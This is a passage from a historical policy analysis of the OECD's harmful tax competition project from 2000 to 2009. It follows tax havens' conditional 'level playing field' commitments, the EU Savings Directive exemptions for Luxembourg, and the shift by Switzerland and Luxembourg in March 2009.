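The Cook Islands signed its letter a month after Jersey. TrustNet, a trust company there, explained the letter to its clients in an article on Mondaq. The government had made all future negotiations conditional on its sovereignty, its economic interests, its fiscal autonomy and a level playing field for "all OECD members and committed jurisdictions". This comparison group is easier to check than the Bahamian one, because anyone can look up who belongs to the OECD and who has signed a letter. But it leaves out Hong Kong and Singapore, which were not OECD members and had not signed letters. The Cook Islands could therefore have had to become more transparent even if these two large rivals did not.

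TrustNet also claimed that the government had "effectively reserved the right to withdraw", even after concluding agreements, whenever it believed that the playing field was not level and that its interests might suffer. Here the company referred to a level field among all jurisdictions, a wider group than it had given earlier. It was writing for customers who did not want their trusts exposed. The Cook Islands could perhaps have withdrawn from a political letter on these grounds, but a signed treaty would normally bind it until it ended the treaty under the treaty's terms.

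The letters compare as follows, going by the accounts of Sears, Mondaq and TrustNet:

| | Bahamas | Guernsey and Jersey | Cook Islands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison group | OECD members and materially competing non-members | Other jurisdictions, including OECD members | OECD members and committed jurisdictions |
| What triggers the duty | Rivals take on equivalent obligations | A treaty partner offers full reciprocity | Negotiations that respect a level playing field throughout |
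| Who judges | Not specified | Not specified | The Cook Islands government |
| What happens if rivals fail | No duty to negotiate, and sanctions on the rivals | Sanctions on the rivals | Withdrawal |
| Dates | Negotiations by January 2004 (criminal) and January 2006 (civil) | In place by 31 December 2005 | First tax year after 2003 (criminal) and after 2005 (civil) |

Antigua and Barbuda committed just before the February deadline, as International Tax Review's *Caribbean tax haven commits to OECD reforms* reported. Its High Commissioner in London, Sir Ronald Sanders, later wrote a paper on the campaign, which the Bahamas Financial Services Board's *Caribbean Countries Have Earned The Right To Compete In Global Financial Services* (2003) summarises. According to the paper, by March 2002 most of the targeted jurisdictions had agreed to work with the OECD only if there was a level playing field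 among all OECD members and the non-members with which they materially competed, which is almost word for word the Bahamian comparison group.

The Bahamas Financial Services Board's *Commitments, Sanctions, International Dialogue* (2002) also reported that most of the havens had committed on condition of a level playing field, and TrustNet wrote that the Bahamas, the British Virgin Islands and Jersey had accepted terms very similar to those of the Cook Islands. Sears went further, saying that all committed jurisdictions "uniformly and collectively" expected their competitors to have given the same commitments in time. All these sources represented centres that gained from presenting a common front, and Sears was describing an expectation, which a government can hold without writing it into its letter. Their accounts make it likely that Antigua and Panama, and perhaps Samoa, attached a condition,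 but only the wording of each letter could confirm this.

It is even less certain whether Niue attached the condition. According to Rawlings, Niue's premier, Sani Lakatani, answered the OECD's demands in 2001 by asking about Switzerland, Luxembourg and "the US state of Delaware". But when Niue committed in April 2002, New Zealand's Inland Revenue reported only a promise of transparency and information exchange by the end of 2005, in *Niue next to co-operate with OECD tax haven work* (2002).

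Panama did very little after it signed. In a later review for the Global Forum, the OECD noted that Panama had been committed to the standards since 2002 but had taken no part in international tax co-operation until very recently.

### What the OECD announced

Readers of the OECD's press releases would hardly have known that the conditions existed. The OECD (2002) was "pleased to announce" that Guernsey and Jersey had made commitments to improve transparency and establish effective exchange of information by 31 December 2005. It used the same sentence for the Cook Islands in March, and for Montserrat, Belize and the British Virgin Islands. It also used the sentence for the Bahamas on 18 March, the day after Allen had stressed that treaty talks depended on the conduct of competitors.

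The OECD's releases on the Channel Islands and the Cook Islands told readers where to find the full letters on its website. They also said that the centres would be invited to the Global Forum to discuss the design of standards, which made a right that Guernsey and Jersey had negotiated look like a courtesy from the OECD. Occasionally the OECD described a commitment differently. St Lucia had only "expressed a willingness to work with the OECD", and Dominica had made "a public statement to commit". These differences suggest that the OECD's staff read the letters closely and knew that some promised less than others.

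The arrangement let the OECD add another name to its total and let Allen tell Bahamians that speculation about a blacklist was over and that their interests were protected. Accounts of the commitments soon left out the conditions. Scoop (2002) reported that New Zealand's revenue minister, Michael Cullen, welcomed the agreement of 31 jurisdictions to introduce transparent tax systems and exchange information by 2005. He did not mention that some of them had agreed to it only if Switzerland did the same.

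### Seven refusals and the list of April 2002

Vanuatu refused to commit for the same reason that others gave for committing conditionally. According to RNZ, New Zealand's public broadcaster, it objected that some wealthy OECD members had not accepted the standards the organisation demanded of poorer non-members. Vanuatu also had a lot to lose, as its tax haven industry contributed 15% of GDP, according to Lal's *The Tax Haven Industry of Vanuatu*.

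Nauru objected to the campaign itself. It had about 10,000 people and 400 offshore banks, all registered to one government mailbox, and Russia's central bank believed that up to $70 billion of Russian mafia money had passed through Nauru's financial system. The Associated Press' *Nauru Defends Pacific Tax Havens* (2001) reports that President Rene Harris told a summit of Pacific leaders in August 2001 that offshore banking was a legitimate opportunity for countries with few resources and that rich states had merely labelled it harmful. He urged the other leaders to stand together. Helen Clark, New Zealand's prime minister, replied that nobody was disputing a country's right to have no taxes, and that the issue was whether scams could continue unhindered. The Cook Islands, Niue and Samoa, members of the same forum, signed commitment letters the following spring.

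A level playing field would not have met Harris's objection. Even if every centre had become transparent on the same day, Nauru would still have lost its banks, since it had little besides secrecy to offer depositors. By contrast, the OECD could in principle have answered Vanuatu's complaint by bringing in Luxembourg and Switzerland.

On 18 April 2002 the OECD published its list of uncooperative tax havens. By then 31 jurisdictions had made commitments, and ITPA, an association of tax planners, named the seven that had not: Andorra, Liechtenstein, Liberia, Monaco, the Marshall Islands, Nauru and Vanuatu. These 38 were three fewer than the 41 that had met the tax haven criteria in 2000, because the OECD no longer counted Barbados, the Maldives and Tonga. TrustNet dismissed the seven as smaller and less developed centres, which was a fair description of Nauru but not of Monaco or Liechtenstein.

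In *The OECD List of Unco-operative Tax Havens* (2002), Gabriel Makhlouf, who chaired the OECD's tax committee, acknowledged that all the committed jurisdictions had concerns about a level playing field. "We understand those concerns," he wrote, and argued that the number of commitments had already gone a long way towards meeting them. He warned that OECD members were preparing defensive measures against the seven listed jurisdictions, to take effect no earlier than April 2003.

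The OECD's list separated governments that had signed from those that had not, regardless of how much each had promised. Vanuatu was on it and the Bahamas was not, although both had said they would not open up before Switzerland did. The Bahamas had put this condition in a letter, together with dates and an offer to negotiate. Conditional letters helped the OECD because they gave governments a reason to prepare and made a later refusal more embarrassing. But the OECD had also shown the remaining centres that they could escape the list without giving up any secrecy yet.

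Vanuatu eventually took that course. Its Council of Ministers agreed to commit amid growing concern about money laundering and terrorism, in a month when sanctions might have begun under the OECD's earlier warning. RNZ later reported that Nauru had also come off the list and that the OECD had invited it to the Global Forum.

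## What the OECD gave in return

The small centres began to bargain as a group a year before the Bahamas and Jersey sent their conditional letters. On 8 and 9 January 2001, Barbados hosted a meeting of 13 OECD countries and 26 non-OECD Commonwealth jurisdictions. Most of the listed Caribbean centres came, and so did Singapore, which the OECD had not listed. Zagaris (2001) reports in *Consultations in Barbados on OECD Harmful Tax Competition Initiative Yield Progress* that the centres got the OECD to promise a more open process and to withdraw its collective memorandum of understanding, a common text for commitments. In exchange, they agreed that the project could go ahead on its basic principles.

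The meeting led to a Joint Working Group of six OECD members and seven other governments, which Australia and Barbados co-chaired. According to the OECD (2001), the group had to find a political process for turning the principles of transparency, non-discrimination and effective exchange of information into commitments, and work out how the Global Forum could become "truly inclusive". The centres were negotiating about a level playing field without Switzerland and Luxembourg, the two OECD members whose conduct worried them most. Neither country belonged to the group or had sent a delegation to Barbados.

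On 28 February the centres asked the OECD 17 questions about what its principles meant. The OECD gave some answers orally but no detailed ones in writing, according to O.F.C. Publications' *Strength In Numbers* (2001). In March the centres set up their own lobby, the International Tax and Investment Organisation (ITIO), with its secretariat in Barbados. Six of the governments on its organising committee had sat on the working group. In May Robert Mathavious, the British Virgin Islands' director of financial services, wrote to the *Financial Times* that the centres wanted reassurance that OECD countries would "themselves observe the standards they demand of others".

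### Washington changes its position

The centres also found a far more powerful ally in the United States. The Clinton administration had led the campaign against tax havens and proposed its own sanctions in 2000. Sullivan (2007), in *Lessons From the Last War on Tax Havens*, describes how a new lobby group, the Center for Freedom and Prosperity, turned the next administration against the project. Conservatives in Congress wrote to O'Neill, the new Treasury Secretary, and the Congressional Black Caucus wrote to him about the fragile economies of the Caribbean. On 10 May 2001 O'Neill said he was troubled by the premise that low tax rates were "somehow suspect" and concerned about unfair treatment of some countries outside the OECD.

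O'Neill still wanted to obtain information. In his July 2001 testimony, *Statement of Paul H. O'Neill Before the Senate Committee On Governmental Affairs*, he called the threat of joint measures by 30 large, developed countries "highly coercive", but wanted to keep it as a last resort against jurisdictions that acted in bad faith. He also acknowledged the centres' main worry, telling the senators that some were wary of exchanging information with the United States unless their competitors did so too.

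Sullivan calls the May announcement the big turning point. But O'Neill said that other members had supported the changes he wanted, and that all the G7 countries had agreed that havens should not face sanctions before OECD members did.

### The 2001 progress report

The OECD published its new terms in November 2001:

| | June 2000 | November 2001 |
|---|---|---|
| Deadline for a commitment | 31 July 2001 | 28 February 2002 |
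| Time to agree a plan after committing | 6 months | 12 months |
| What a centre had to promise | Transparency, information exchange and an end to rules that attract business without substantial activities | Transparency and information exchange |
| When joint sanctions could begin | 31 July 2001 | No earlier than against OECD members with harmful regimes |

The OECD did not relax the duty to exchange information or the deadline of 2005 for meeting it.

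The OECD had trouble with the "no substantial activities" test from the start because it could not say how much activity was substantial. In practice it looked for ring-fencing, where a country denies its own residents a tax break or limits the break to business done abroad. O'Neill objected that this test could apply only to a centre with an income tax. It could cover a place that taxed foreigners less than its own residents, but not the Cayman Islands, which had no direct taxes.

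The OECD kept the test in its definition of a tax haven but stopped using it to decide which centres were uncooperative. A centre could now stay off the list and still host companies that did hardly any work there. Centres that had committed earlier could revise their promises. The OECD assured them, in the questions and answers that Inland Revenue published, that it would not hold them to a higher standard than centres that signed later.

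Some OECD members disliked the new terms. Luxembourg renewed its abstention and complained, in a footnote to the OECD's report, that the project was moving further away from combating harmful competition over the location of economic activities. Belgium and Portugal later explained that they were concerned about the project's balance because the OECD kept applying the ring-fencing test to its own members, so they too were asking for a level playing field.

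The easier terms probably helped persuade the 20 centres that committed between February and April 2002, but the approaching deadline and the OECD's willingness to accept conditional letters may have mattered just as much.

### How equal timing weakened the threat

The new rule answered a fair complaint, since members with equally poor practices had been safe from sanctions until April 2003 at the earliest. But the rule set no date. Joint sanctions against havens could not start before joint sanctions against members with harmful regimes, and the members decided when, if ever, those would start. If France wanted its partners to act against Vanuatu, it also had to be willing to act against Belgium or Ireland, which would take part in the decision.

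A centre weighs both the damage a threat would do and the chance that someone will carry it out. In the invented example of the six centres, a penalty of 20 is enough to make the first centre open if the penalty is certain. If the centre thinks sanctions have only a one-in-four chance of being imposed, the penalty has to be 80.

Members could have removed the obstacle by reforming, since the rule would no longer protect anyone once they had no harmful regimes left. By early 2004 they had almost none. The OECD reported that of the 47 regimes it had identified in 2000, members had abolished or were abolishing 18 and had amended 14, and that further analysis had found 13 to be harmless. Of the remaining two, it was still studying a Swiss practice and was concerned that a Luxembourg holding company regime lacked effective exchange of information.

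These reforms had little to do with what the centres wanted from Switzerland. O'Neill had told the Senate that the rule would cover members with poor transparency or information exchange, and that havens could watch whether members with large financial centres changed their practices. The November 2001 text mentioned only members with harmful preferential regimes. The secrecy of private bank accounts was not among the 47 regimes on the OECD's list, so Switzerland could have reformed all its listed regimes and kept that secrecy.

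In 2004 the OECD set out a procedure for joint sanctions. A member that wanted its partners to act would describe the harmful practice and the measures it was already taking, and the others would discuss whether to do the same. Sanctions had been possible for ten months by then, and five of the seven uncooperative havens were still on the OECD's list. Sullivan writes that the OECD later admitted publicly that it had no intention of pursuing sanctions. The political scientist J.C. Sharman, whose book *Havens in a Storm* (2006) Sullivan was reviewing, called the threat a "bluff".

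The centres were still under some pressure. Any country could act alone, and the United States had ended several treaties with low-tax jurisdictions over the previous 20 years. Sharman also argues that havens compete mainly on reputation, so the list harmed them even without sanctions. Bermuda advertised its absence from the list. However, the Bahamas had shown that a conditional letter was enough to stay off it.

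### A say in the standard

The centres also gained influence over the rules. In April 2002 the Commonwealth Secretariat brought ITIO members and the OECD together in St Lucia. The Bahamas Financial Services Board (BFSB) reported that the ITIO afterwards welcomed signs that the OECD would help with "elaborating a framework for establishing a level playing field".

The tax havens first gained real influence in technical matters. The British Virgin Islands and France jointly chaired a group on accounting records, which first met in the Cayman Islands in October 2002. The group agreed to write standards that would apply inside the OECD as well as outside it. A separate contact group, whose members included Panama, Samoa and the Cayman Islands, planned the next full meeting of the Global Forum, on the level playing field.

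That meeting took place in Ottawa on 14 and 15 October 2003. Terepai Maoate, deputy prime minister of the Cook Islands, chaired it with Gabriel Makhlouf of the OECD's tax committee. BFSB's *OECD's Global Forum on Taxation* reproduces their closing statement, in which the 40 governments present recognised that "a global level playing field does not yet exist". The governments agreed to look for ways to involve significant financial centres that were not taking part.

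Eleven weeks before the first date in the Bahamian commitment, the chairman of the OECD's own tax committee put his name to a statement that the playing field was not level. The statement was very useful to centres with conditional letters, because the OECD could now hardly accuse them of bad faith for waiting. It did not formally release the Bahamas, which had never agreed to let the Global Forum decide whether its conditions were met.

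Sullivan writes that in 2003 the condition also came to cover outside competitors such as Hong Kong and Singapore. The Bahamian wording had arguably covered them since 2002, but the Ottawa statement gave their inclusion some official support. Sullivan calls the condition the "Isle of Man clause", which suggests that the island did attach one to its commitment.

The Ottawa meeting also created a sub-group to propose how to level the playing field, and the Forum endorsed its plan in Berlin in June 2004. BFSB's *Global Level Playing Field* summarises the plan, under which governments would improve their own practices and negotiate bilateral agreements on terms that suited them. Together they would also review the practices of financial centres, assess how far these had converged, and bring in the important centres that had stayed outside.

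The sub-group argued that no country should profit from staying out of the process. The BFSB's summary gives dates for the review, which was to produce a factual report in 2005, but no deadline for outsiders to join. The process did at least give the small centres a strong position. By late 2005, ten of the sub-group's 18 members, including the Bahamas, Jersey and the Cayman Islands, were not in the OECD. Less than five years earlier, the centres could not get written answers to their questions.

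### The survey of 82 economies

The Berlin plan led to the first attempt to measure how level the playing field was. Governments filled in a standard questionnaire on their laws as they stood at the end of 2005. More than 130 representatives of 55 governments discussed a draft in Melbourne in November 2005, and the OECD released the final report, *Tax Co-operation 2006*, in May 2006. It covered all OECD members, the centres the OECD had targeted in 2000, and other financial centres such as Hong Kong and Singapore.

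The tables, which the OECD updated in *Tax Co-operation 2007* (2007), show which laws and agreements allowed each country to exchange tax information. They also show whether its authorities could obtain bank records, and whether companies, trusts, partnerships and foundations had to keep accounts and records of their owners. A Bahamian official could check whether Switzerland had accepted the same duties as the Bahamas. Richard Hay, a London tax lawyer whose commentary the BFSB summarised, expected the comparison to affect which centres succeeded in an industry with $2 trillion in annual revenue.

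The survey did not add up the results, however. The Commonwealth Secretariat's *Assessing the Playing Field* (2007), a study by Camille Stoll-Davey of Oxford University, tried to fill this gap for 25 of the 82 economies. It found that almost all of them had some way to exchange information and that almost all had limits on what they could give. It saw no evidence that OECD countries had better laws overall than the small centres. The following table combines some of the agreement counts in *Assessing the Playing Field* with the main legal limits that it took from the survey:

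| | Double taxation treaties | Separate information agreements | Main limit on exchange |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 55 | 30 | Some states do not record who really owns a company |
| Switzerland | 68 | 0 | Generally only for tax fraud and similar cases |
| Luxembourg | 46 | 0 | Restricted access to bank information in civil cases |
| Singapore | 49 | 0 | Only if Singapore needs the information for its own taxes |
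| Cayman Islands | 0 | 1 | None |
| British Virgin Islands | 0 | 1 | None |
| Samoa | 0 | 0 | Criminal cases only |

It would have been hard to reach a verdict. The Cayman Islands could answer any proper request made under an agreement, but had an agreement only with the United States. Switzerland had treaties with 68 countries but would tell most of them very little. Nobody had decided whether good laws could make up for a lack of partners, or how many partners were enough.

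*Assessing the Playing Field* also notes that the survey covered laws and administrative arrangements, not what countries did in practice. A centre might have had every necessary power and still taken years to answer a request for information.

Even a clear result would not have settled the conditional commitments, because the letters used different comparison groups. If Hong Kong alone had refused to co-operate, the field might have been level for the Cook Islands but not for the Bahamas. The governments under review could also comment on the draft, and probably few of them wanted a verdict. Declaring the field level would have required centres like the Bahamas to act, while naming the countries that kept it uneven would have meant naming some OECD members.

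The Forum offered centres public recognition for good laws. According to BFSB's *Global Forum Reports on Progress and Next Steps*, it also asked governments at the Melbourne meeting to treat the OECD's list from 2000 as a historical document and to rely on current facts. This helped centres that were still on national blacklists copied from the OECD's list.

The OECD came closest to a verdict on the level playing field in October 2007. According to BFSB's *Global Forum on Taxation* (2007), it stated that there could be no level playing field while "significant jurisdictions" were unwilling to implement the standards. It did not name those jurisdictions in that sentence. A centre that wanted to wait could quote the statement, as it could the 2003 Ottawa statement.

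### What the Commonwealth study counted

In the Commonwealth study, the ten OECD countries had an average of 74 double taxation treaties each, while the eight ITIO members averaged fewer than six. Double taxation treaties usually provide for the exchange of information, but they also reduce the tax on investment between the two countries. A separate information agreement does not reduce tax, and it was usually all that the small centres could get.

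The study illustrates this cost with an investor whose home country taxes foreign income at 25% and gives no credit for tax paid abroad. If she invests in a country that has no treaty with her own and withholds another 25%, she loses half the income to tax. If a treaty cuts the withholding tax to 5%, she loses 30%. On this view, a level playing field requires equal benefits as well as equal duties, so centres that had to supply information without getting a treaty were still at a disadvantage.

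The argument suits Barbados, which had 23 double taxation treaties, better than the Cayman Islands, which had no direct tax for a treaty to reduce. O'Neill had given the absence of taxes as a reason why the United States did not sign full treaties with such jurisdictions. The ITIO, which had an interest in the result, commissioned the study, as BFSB's *Offshore vs Onshore Regulation* (2007) reported. The ITIO's deputy chair, Malcolm Couch, claimed that the study proved big countries had no moral or legal edge over small ones. It did show that many OECD members had gaps in their own laws. But it counted both a missing rule on how long to keep records and a refusal to help in civil cases as "limitations", although the refusal matters far more to a foreign tax authority.

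### Fairer rules or years of delay

Sharman concluded that the small havens had won by 2002. In his view, those with conditional letters "were in effect not committed to anything". Sullivan agreed that the OECD had achieved too little. He thought the later deadline and the loss of the "no substantial activities" test had hardly mattered, and that the damage came from letting centres off the list in return for conditional promises.

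His main evidence is a count of agreements. If each of the 33 committed jurisdictions had signed one with each of the 30 OECD members, there would have been 990, but in mid-2007 he found only about 15, with another 40 in preparation. The benchmark of 990 is unrealistically high, because some pairs, such as Iceland and Niue, hardly need an agreement. His count of 15 also looks low, because *Assessing the Playing Field* lists 18 that the United States alone had with jurisdictions the OECD had targeted.

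O'Neill had counted only six such American agreements in 2001, so the United States tripled its number while the centres were saying that the field was not level. Other OECD members obtained very few. The condition seems to have protected the centres much better from France and Germany than from the United States, which few of them could risk refusing.

There is also a good case that the rules became fairer and that the centres changed. The OECD reported that by 2004 the vast majority of committed jurisdictions had abolished bearer shares, which belong to whoever holds the certificate, or had made sure that a custodian held them. Many had begun to regulate the firms that set up companies and trusts. By the end of 2005 the Cayman Islands and the British Virgin Islands had the laws they needed to answer requests. This is what one would expect of centres that meant to open once their rivals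 did, but they also needed these laws for their agreements with the United States. Samoa and Vanuatu could still answer requests only in criminal cases, which looks more like stalling.

The tax lost to the delay is harder to estimate. Sullivan pointed out that deposits in Cayman banks had tripled since the OECD's project began, but his figure includes money held by companies and investment funds as well as by evaders. He also doubted that the missing agreements would have caught many people, since they provided only for exchange of information on request. In the United States, taxpayers declared 96% of the income that banks and companies reported to the authorities and 46% of the income that nobody reported. He thought compliance under such agreements would be no better than the lower figure. If he was right, the obligation that the centres delayed was fairly weak.

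The sub-group planned to meet again in November 2007 to discuss how to encourage the countries that still fell short. It had been working for almost four years, and neither Switzerland nor Luxembourg was a member.

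## How Switzerland and Luxembourg held up the condition until 2009

Luxembourg also had a level-playing-field condition, but unlike the Bahamian one, it was part of European Union law. Under the Savings Directive of 2003, Luxembourg did not have to exchange information automatically until Switzerland, four small European states and the United States had agreed to exchange it on request. Meanwhile, the centres in the Caribbean and the Pacific were waiting for Luxembourg and Switzerland.

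### Names or money

The directive dealt with the interest that people earn on savings in another member state. EU governments can change tax law only by unanimous agreement, so each of the 15 members had a veto. Pitteloud and Oberson's *The Fight Against Tax Havens, Bank Secrecy, and Base Erosion* (2025) traces the compromise to a summit at Santa Maria da Feira, in Portugal, in June 2000. Exchange of information would be the ultimate goal, but for a transitional period Austria, Belgium and Luxembourg could deduct a tax from the interest instead. The EU would also seek equivalent measures from six non-members (the United States, Switzerland, Liechtenstein, Monaco, Andorra and San Marino) and from ten dependent territories, including Jersey and the Cayman Islands.

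If the dentist in Lyon had kept her savings in Frankfurt after July 2005, France would automatically have received her name, her account number and the amount of interest she earned. A bank in Luxembourg would instead have deducted 15% of the interest. On €1,000 of interest, the deduction would have been €150, of which Luxembourg would have kept a quarter and sent France €112.50 without identifying her. The rate was due to rise to 20% in 2008 and 35% in July 2011, according to the Bahamas Financial Services Board's *EUSD Developments* (2004).

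A 35% deduction might have brought France about as much as its own tax on the interest. But it applied only to the interest, so any earnings the dentist had deposited without declaring them stayed hidden. The exchange of information was also one-sided, because the other members had to report Luxembourg residents' accounts to Luxembourg but received no such reports from it.

The directive's preamble, which the British government reproduces in its guidance page *European Directive on the Taxation of Savings*, attributes the exemption to "structural differences" in the three countries. It also warns of capital flight, so the directive was to take effect only once the non-members and the territories were applying equivalent measures. Sharman (2008) argues that the belief that capital was increasingly mobile both motivated the EU's efforts and undermined them. Governments wanted a common rule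 because savings could move easily, and Luxembourg could use the same argument to insist that the rule also cover Switzerland.

### What would end the transition

Jean-Claude Juncker, Luxembourg's prime minister, had wanted even more. In late 2002 he said that "equivalent measures" had to mean "identical measures" for members and non-members alike, and that otherwise he would have to veto the directive, as International Tax Review reported. In January 2003 the finance ministers settled on a compromise, which became Article 10 of *Council Directive 2003/48/EC* (2003). The three countries could keep withholding tax until both of these things had happened:

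- The EU had agreements in force with Switzerland, Liechtenstein, San Marino, Monaco and Andorra, under which all five exchanged information on interest on request and also withheld tax at the same rates as Luxembourg.
- The Council, in which the member governments vote, had agreed unanimously that the United States was committed to exchanging the same information on request.

Even then, the transition would last until the end of the next full fiscal year. If San Marino had been the last to comply, in March 2010, Luxembourg could have kept withholding tax until the end of 2011, assuming the fiscal year matches the calendar year.

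Article 10 was much more precise than the Bahamian letter. It named every member of the comparison group and used the OECD's 2002 model agreement to define what they had to do. However, it set no final date, and it gave Luxembourg a veto over whether its own condition had been met, because the Council had to decide unanimously on both the agreements with the five neighbours and the finding on the United States. The Bahamas had left open who would judge its rivals and in practice judged them itself, a power that Luxembourg held under European law.

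The members treated the United States inconsistently. It was unlikely to take part, since President Bush's economic adviser, Larry Lindsey, had said in October 2002 that there was "zero interest" in the directive, according to the Bahamas Financial Services Board's *EU Savings Directive* (2002). In January 2003 the finance ministers decided that the United States already had equivalent measures and dropped it from the list of countries that had to act before the directive could start, although Pitteloud and Oberson point out that it does not seem to have adopted any significant ones. Yet the ministers kept the United States in Article 10, so Luxembourg did not have to give up secrecy unless the United States took part.

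### Switzerland's terms

Switzerland was unwilling to name its banks' clients. It offered instead to withhold 35% of the interest of EU residents and give the proceeds to the EU, and to exchange information only in cases of suspected tax fraud. Frits Bolkestein, the EU's tax commissioner, reported in late 2002 that there was a basis for agreement with Switzerland on everything except exchanging information on request. Two months later, the finance ministers made exchange on request by Switzerland a condition for ending Luxembourg's exemption, knowing that Switzerland had already refused it.

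The exception for fraud was narrow. Pitteloud, a Swiss diplomat, and Oberson, a Geneva tax lawyer, explain how Swiss courts read the similar phrase "tax fraud and the like" in the country's 1996 treaty with the United States. The taxpayer had to have done something cunning, such as using false documents or building what the courts called a scheme of lies. Switzerland would not give a client's name to her government just because she had left a Zurich account off her tax return.

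These terms were enough for the directive to take effect on 1 July 2005. That day, 22 of the then 25 members began to exchange information, and Austria, Belgium and Luxembourg began to withhold tax. The Bahamas Financial Services Board's *Savings Tax Directive Now in Effect* (2005) reported that separate agreements with Switzerland and the other four neighbours took effect on the same day. A level-playing-field condition could therefore work, since Switzerland and Luxembourg accepted a new duty at the same time and neither could win clients from the other by refusing it. But the duty let both keep their clients' names secret, and the United States, which would not accept even that duty, had been excused.

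### Who was waiting for whom

The Bahamas would negotiate information exchange once its competitors, including Switzerland and Luxembourg, had taken on equivalent obligations. Luxembourg would exchange information automatically once Switzerland, the four smaller neighbours and the United States had agreed to exchange it on request. The finance minister of Monaco, one of the four, said in turn that it would follow suit if the directive included countries like Luxembourg and Switzerland, according to Private Banker International, which identified him as Gilles Tonelli. Andorra's prime minister asked in 2003 what the United States, Singapore and Taiwan thought of the directive, because he expected money to move there.

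Luxembourg and Monaco could have solved their part of the problem by acting on the same day. Switzerland was a harder case because it had made no conditional promise that others could trigger by going first. As long as it was content to keep its secrecy, the centres waiting for it could keep waiting. The OECD had no penalty that its members were willing to use against Switzerland, so Switzerland was in the same position as the seventh centre in the invented example.

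Jersey and the Cayman Islands, which had made commitments to the OECD while Luxembourg had not, were also among the territories whose co-operation the EU wanted before its own directive could start. To win them over, the EU let them choose between exchanging information and levying a withholding tax, as Rawlings explains. It did not negotiate with independent centres in the Caribbean, the Pacific or South-East Asia, so savers could still avoid the new tax by moving their money from Luxembourg to Nassau or Singapore.

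These conditions concerned different duties. The OECD was asking small centres only for exchange on request, while Article 10 excused Luxembourg only from automatic exchange. The directive therefore gave Luxembourg no reason to refuse a French request about a named taxpayer. Luxembourg restricted access to bank information in civil cases anyway, and small centres could cite this restriction whatever happened to the directive.

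In 2002 the Isle of Man made a commitment that did not depend on Switzerland. It committed itself to the EU's code of conduct for business taxation, under which members had agreed in 1997 to curb harmful tax competition. According to the Isle of Man Government's *Code of Conduct for Business Taxation and Fair Taxation from 2002*, the island changed its laws and removed any potentially harmful measures by the end of 2005. In effect it promised to match EU members, whose tax rules a standing group was already assessing. The island therefore knew what it had to do and could point to 15 governments with the same obligations. But the code dealt with business taxation, so it did nothing to open private bank accounts, and a similar promise to match EU members on bank information would have run into Luxembourg's exemption.

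### The calls to suspend the letters

The compromise of January 2003 angered the small centres. Within days, Panama and Antigua wrote to the OECD to protest, and the Cayman Islands wrote to the European Commission that the exemptions had compromised the OECD's project. John Delaney's newspaper column *The Unlevel Playing Field For The World’s Financial Centres*, on BahamasB2B, expressed surprise that the Bahamas had made no official comment, given the conditions in its letter.

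Opponents of the OECD used this to argue that tax havens were no longer bound by their commitments. The Bahamas Financial Services Board's *OECD Commitment Letters No Longer Binding?* (2003) reproduces a statement by the Center for Freedom and Prosperity, the Washington group that had lobbied O'Neill in 2001, and its allies. In it, Veronique de Rugy of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argued that the new scheme clearly failed the conditions in the letters, and that low-tax jurisdictions could therefore "reclaim their fiscal sovereignty". Daniel Mitchell of the conservative Heritage Foundation urged the Bahamas to tell the OECD that it was no longer bound, "following the examples" of Antigua, Panama and the Cayman Islands. This overstated what those three had done, since their letters protested that the other side had broken the bargain but did not withdraw from it.

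The OECD's secretary-general, Donald Johnston, reportedly wrote to EU heads of government in January that they had endangered the global campaign against tax cheats by excusing three of their members. In February the G7 finance ministers called a level playing field "crucial". The Bahamas Financial Services Board's *STEP Appeals to OECD For Level Playing Field* (2003) quotes Richard Hay, who was speaking for the Society of Trust and Estate Practitioners, a professional body. He expected smaller states to try to withdraw their commitments unless the OECD could bind its own members.

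The Center for Freedom and Prosperity renewed its call in October, just before the Global Forum met in Ottawa. In a memorandum summarised in the Bahamas Financial Services Board's *No Level Playing Field*, Mitchell advised centres to withdraw or at least suspend their letters. He argued that this was legally correct because the OECD had not met its own obligations. More than 40 representatives of over 15 jurisdictions attended the Center's own meeting the day before the Forum opened, according to the Bahamas Financial Services Board's *Absence of Level Playing Field?* (2003). Afterwards the Center announced that the OECD had suffered a "major defeat".

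None of the centres seems to have formally taken the advice. The Forum's closing statement, part of which appears in the Bahamas Financial Services Board's *Level Playing Field*, recorded that "virtually all participants reaffirmed their commitments" to the principles of information exchange. Vanuatu had made a new commitment that May, when Luxembourg's exemption was common knowledge. A centre that withdrew its letter could have expected to go onto the OECD's list of uncooperative tax havens, but by March 2009 only Andorra, Liechtenstein and Monaco were still on it, and they had been there since 2002.

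St Vincent and the Grenadines came closest to a suspension. According to Rawlings, at the Forum's June 2004 meeting it got the wording changed from saying that countries "should" exchange information by 2006 to saying that they were "encouraged" to do so. It then kept its commitment but decided not to exchange information by that date unless the question of the level playing field had been settled.

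Mitchell had a reasonable case that the condition was unmet, but a centre that withdrew its letter would have risked going back on the list and gained no new freedom. Some people in the industry were comfortable waiting. One of them, whom Rawlings interviewed in Guernsey in December 2003, thought that a global level playing field would take a long time to achieve, if it ever came, and that without one there were "still a lot of opportunities" for centres like his.

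The Center also misjudged the directive. It announced in October 2003 that the scheme had collapsed, and Mitchell had called it highly unlikely that anyone could put the revised version into effect. The directive came into force less than two years later, but it did not create the level playing field that the small centres wanted, because Switzerland and Luxembourg were still protecting their clients' names.

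### March 2009

This changed within about two weeks. Some G20 members had asked the OECD for information on uncooperative jurisdictions, and on 5 March 2009 it sent them data on each country's progress towards meeting the standard on information exchange. A week later the OECD's secretary-general, Angel Gurría, met Luc Frieden, Luxembourg's treasury minister. In a letter to Frieden the next day, available on the Luxembourg government's website, Gurría tried both to calm Luxembourg and to hurry it along (OECD 2009).

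Gurría assured Frieden that the OECD was not drawing up new criteria for tax havens and that none of its members met the old ones. The standard required countries to exchange information only on request, and a tax authority had to use every means available at home before asking another country. Meeting the standard would require "only limited exceptions" to bank secrecy. But Gurría also told him that the G20 would use the data amid "hardening attitudes and mounting pressures to act", and that the experts regarded 12 agreements as a good sign of progress.

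On 13 March, the date of the letter, Switzerland announced that it would renegotiate its tax treaties to include the OECD's standard. Austria, Belgium and Luxembourg made similar announcements. The Bahamas Financial Services Board's *Tax Cooperation* (2009) adds that Singapore and Hong Kong intended to remove legal obstacles to exchanging information and that Andorra and Liechtenstein were moving in the same direction. Gurría expected Monaco to follow. Every country that the Bahamas could reasonably have had in mind in 2002 had now promised roughly what the Bahamas had.

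Prime Minister Ingraham responded before the end of the month. He reaffirmed the 2002 commitment and announced that the Bahamas was ready to negotiate and conclude agreements. He cited "much progress" towards a level playing field, with the standards "being accepted" by OECD members and by non-members that sold services similar to those of the Bahamas. This is almost exactly the comparison group in the second condition of the Bahamian letter.

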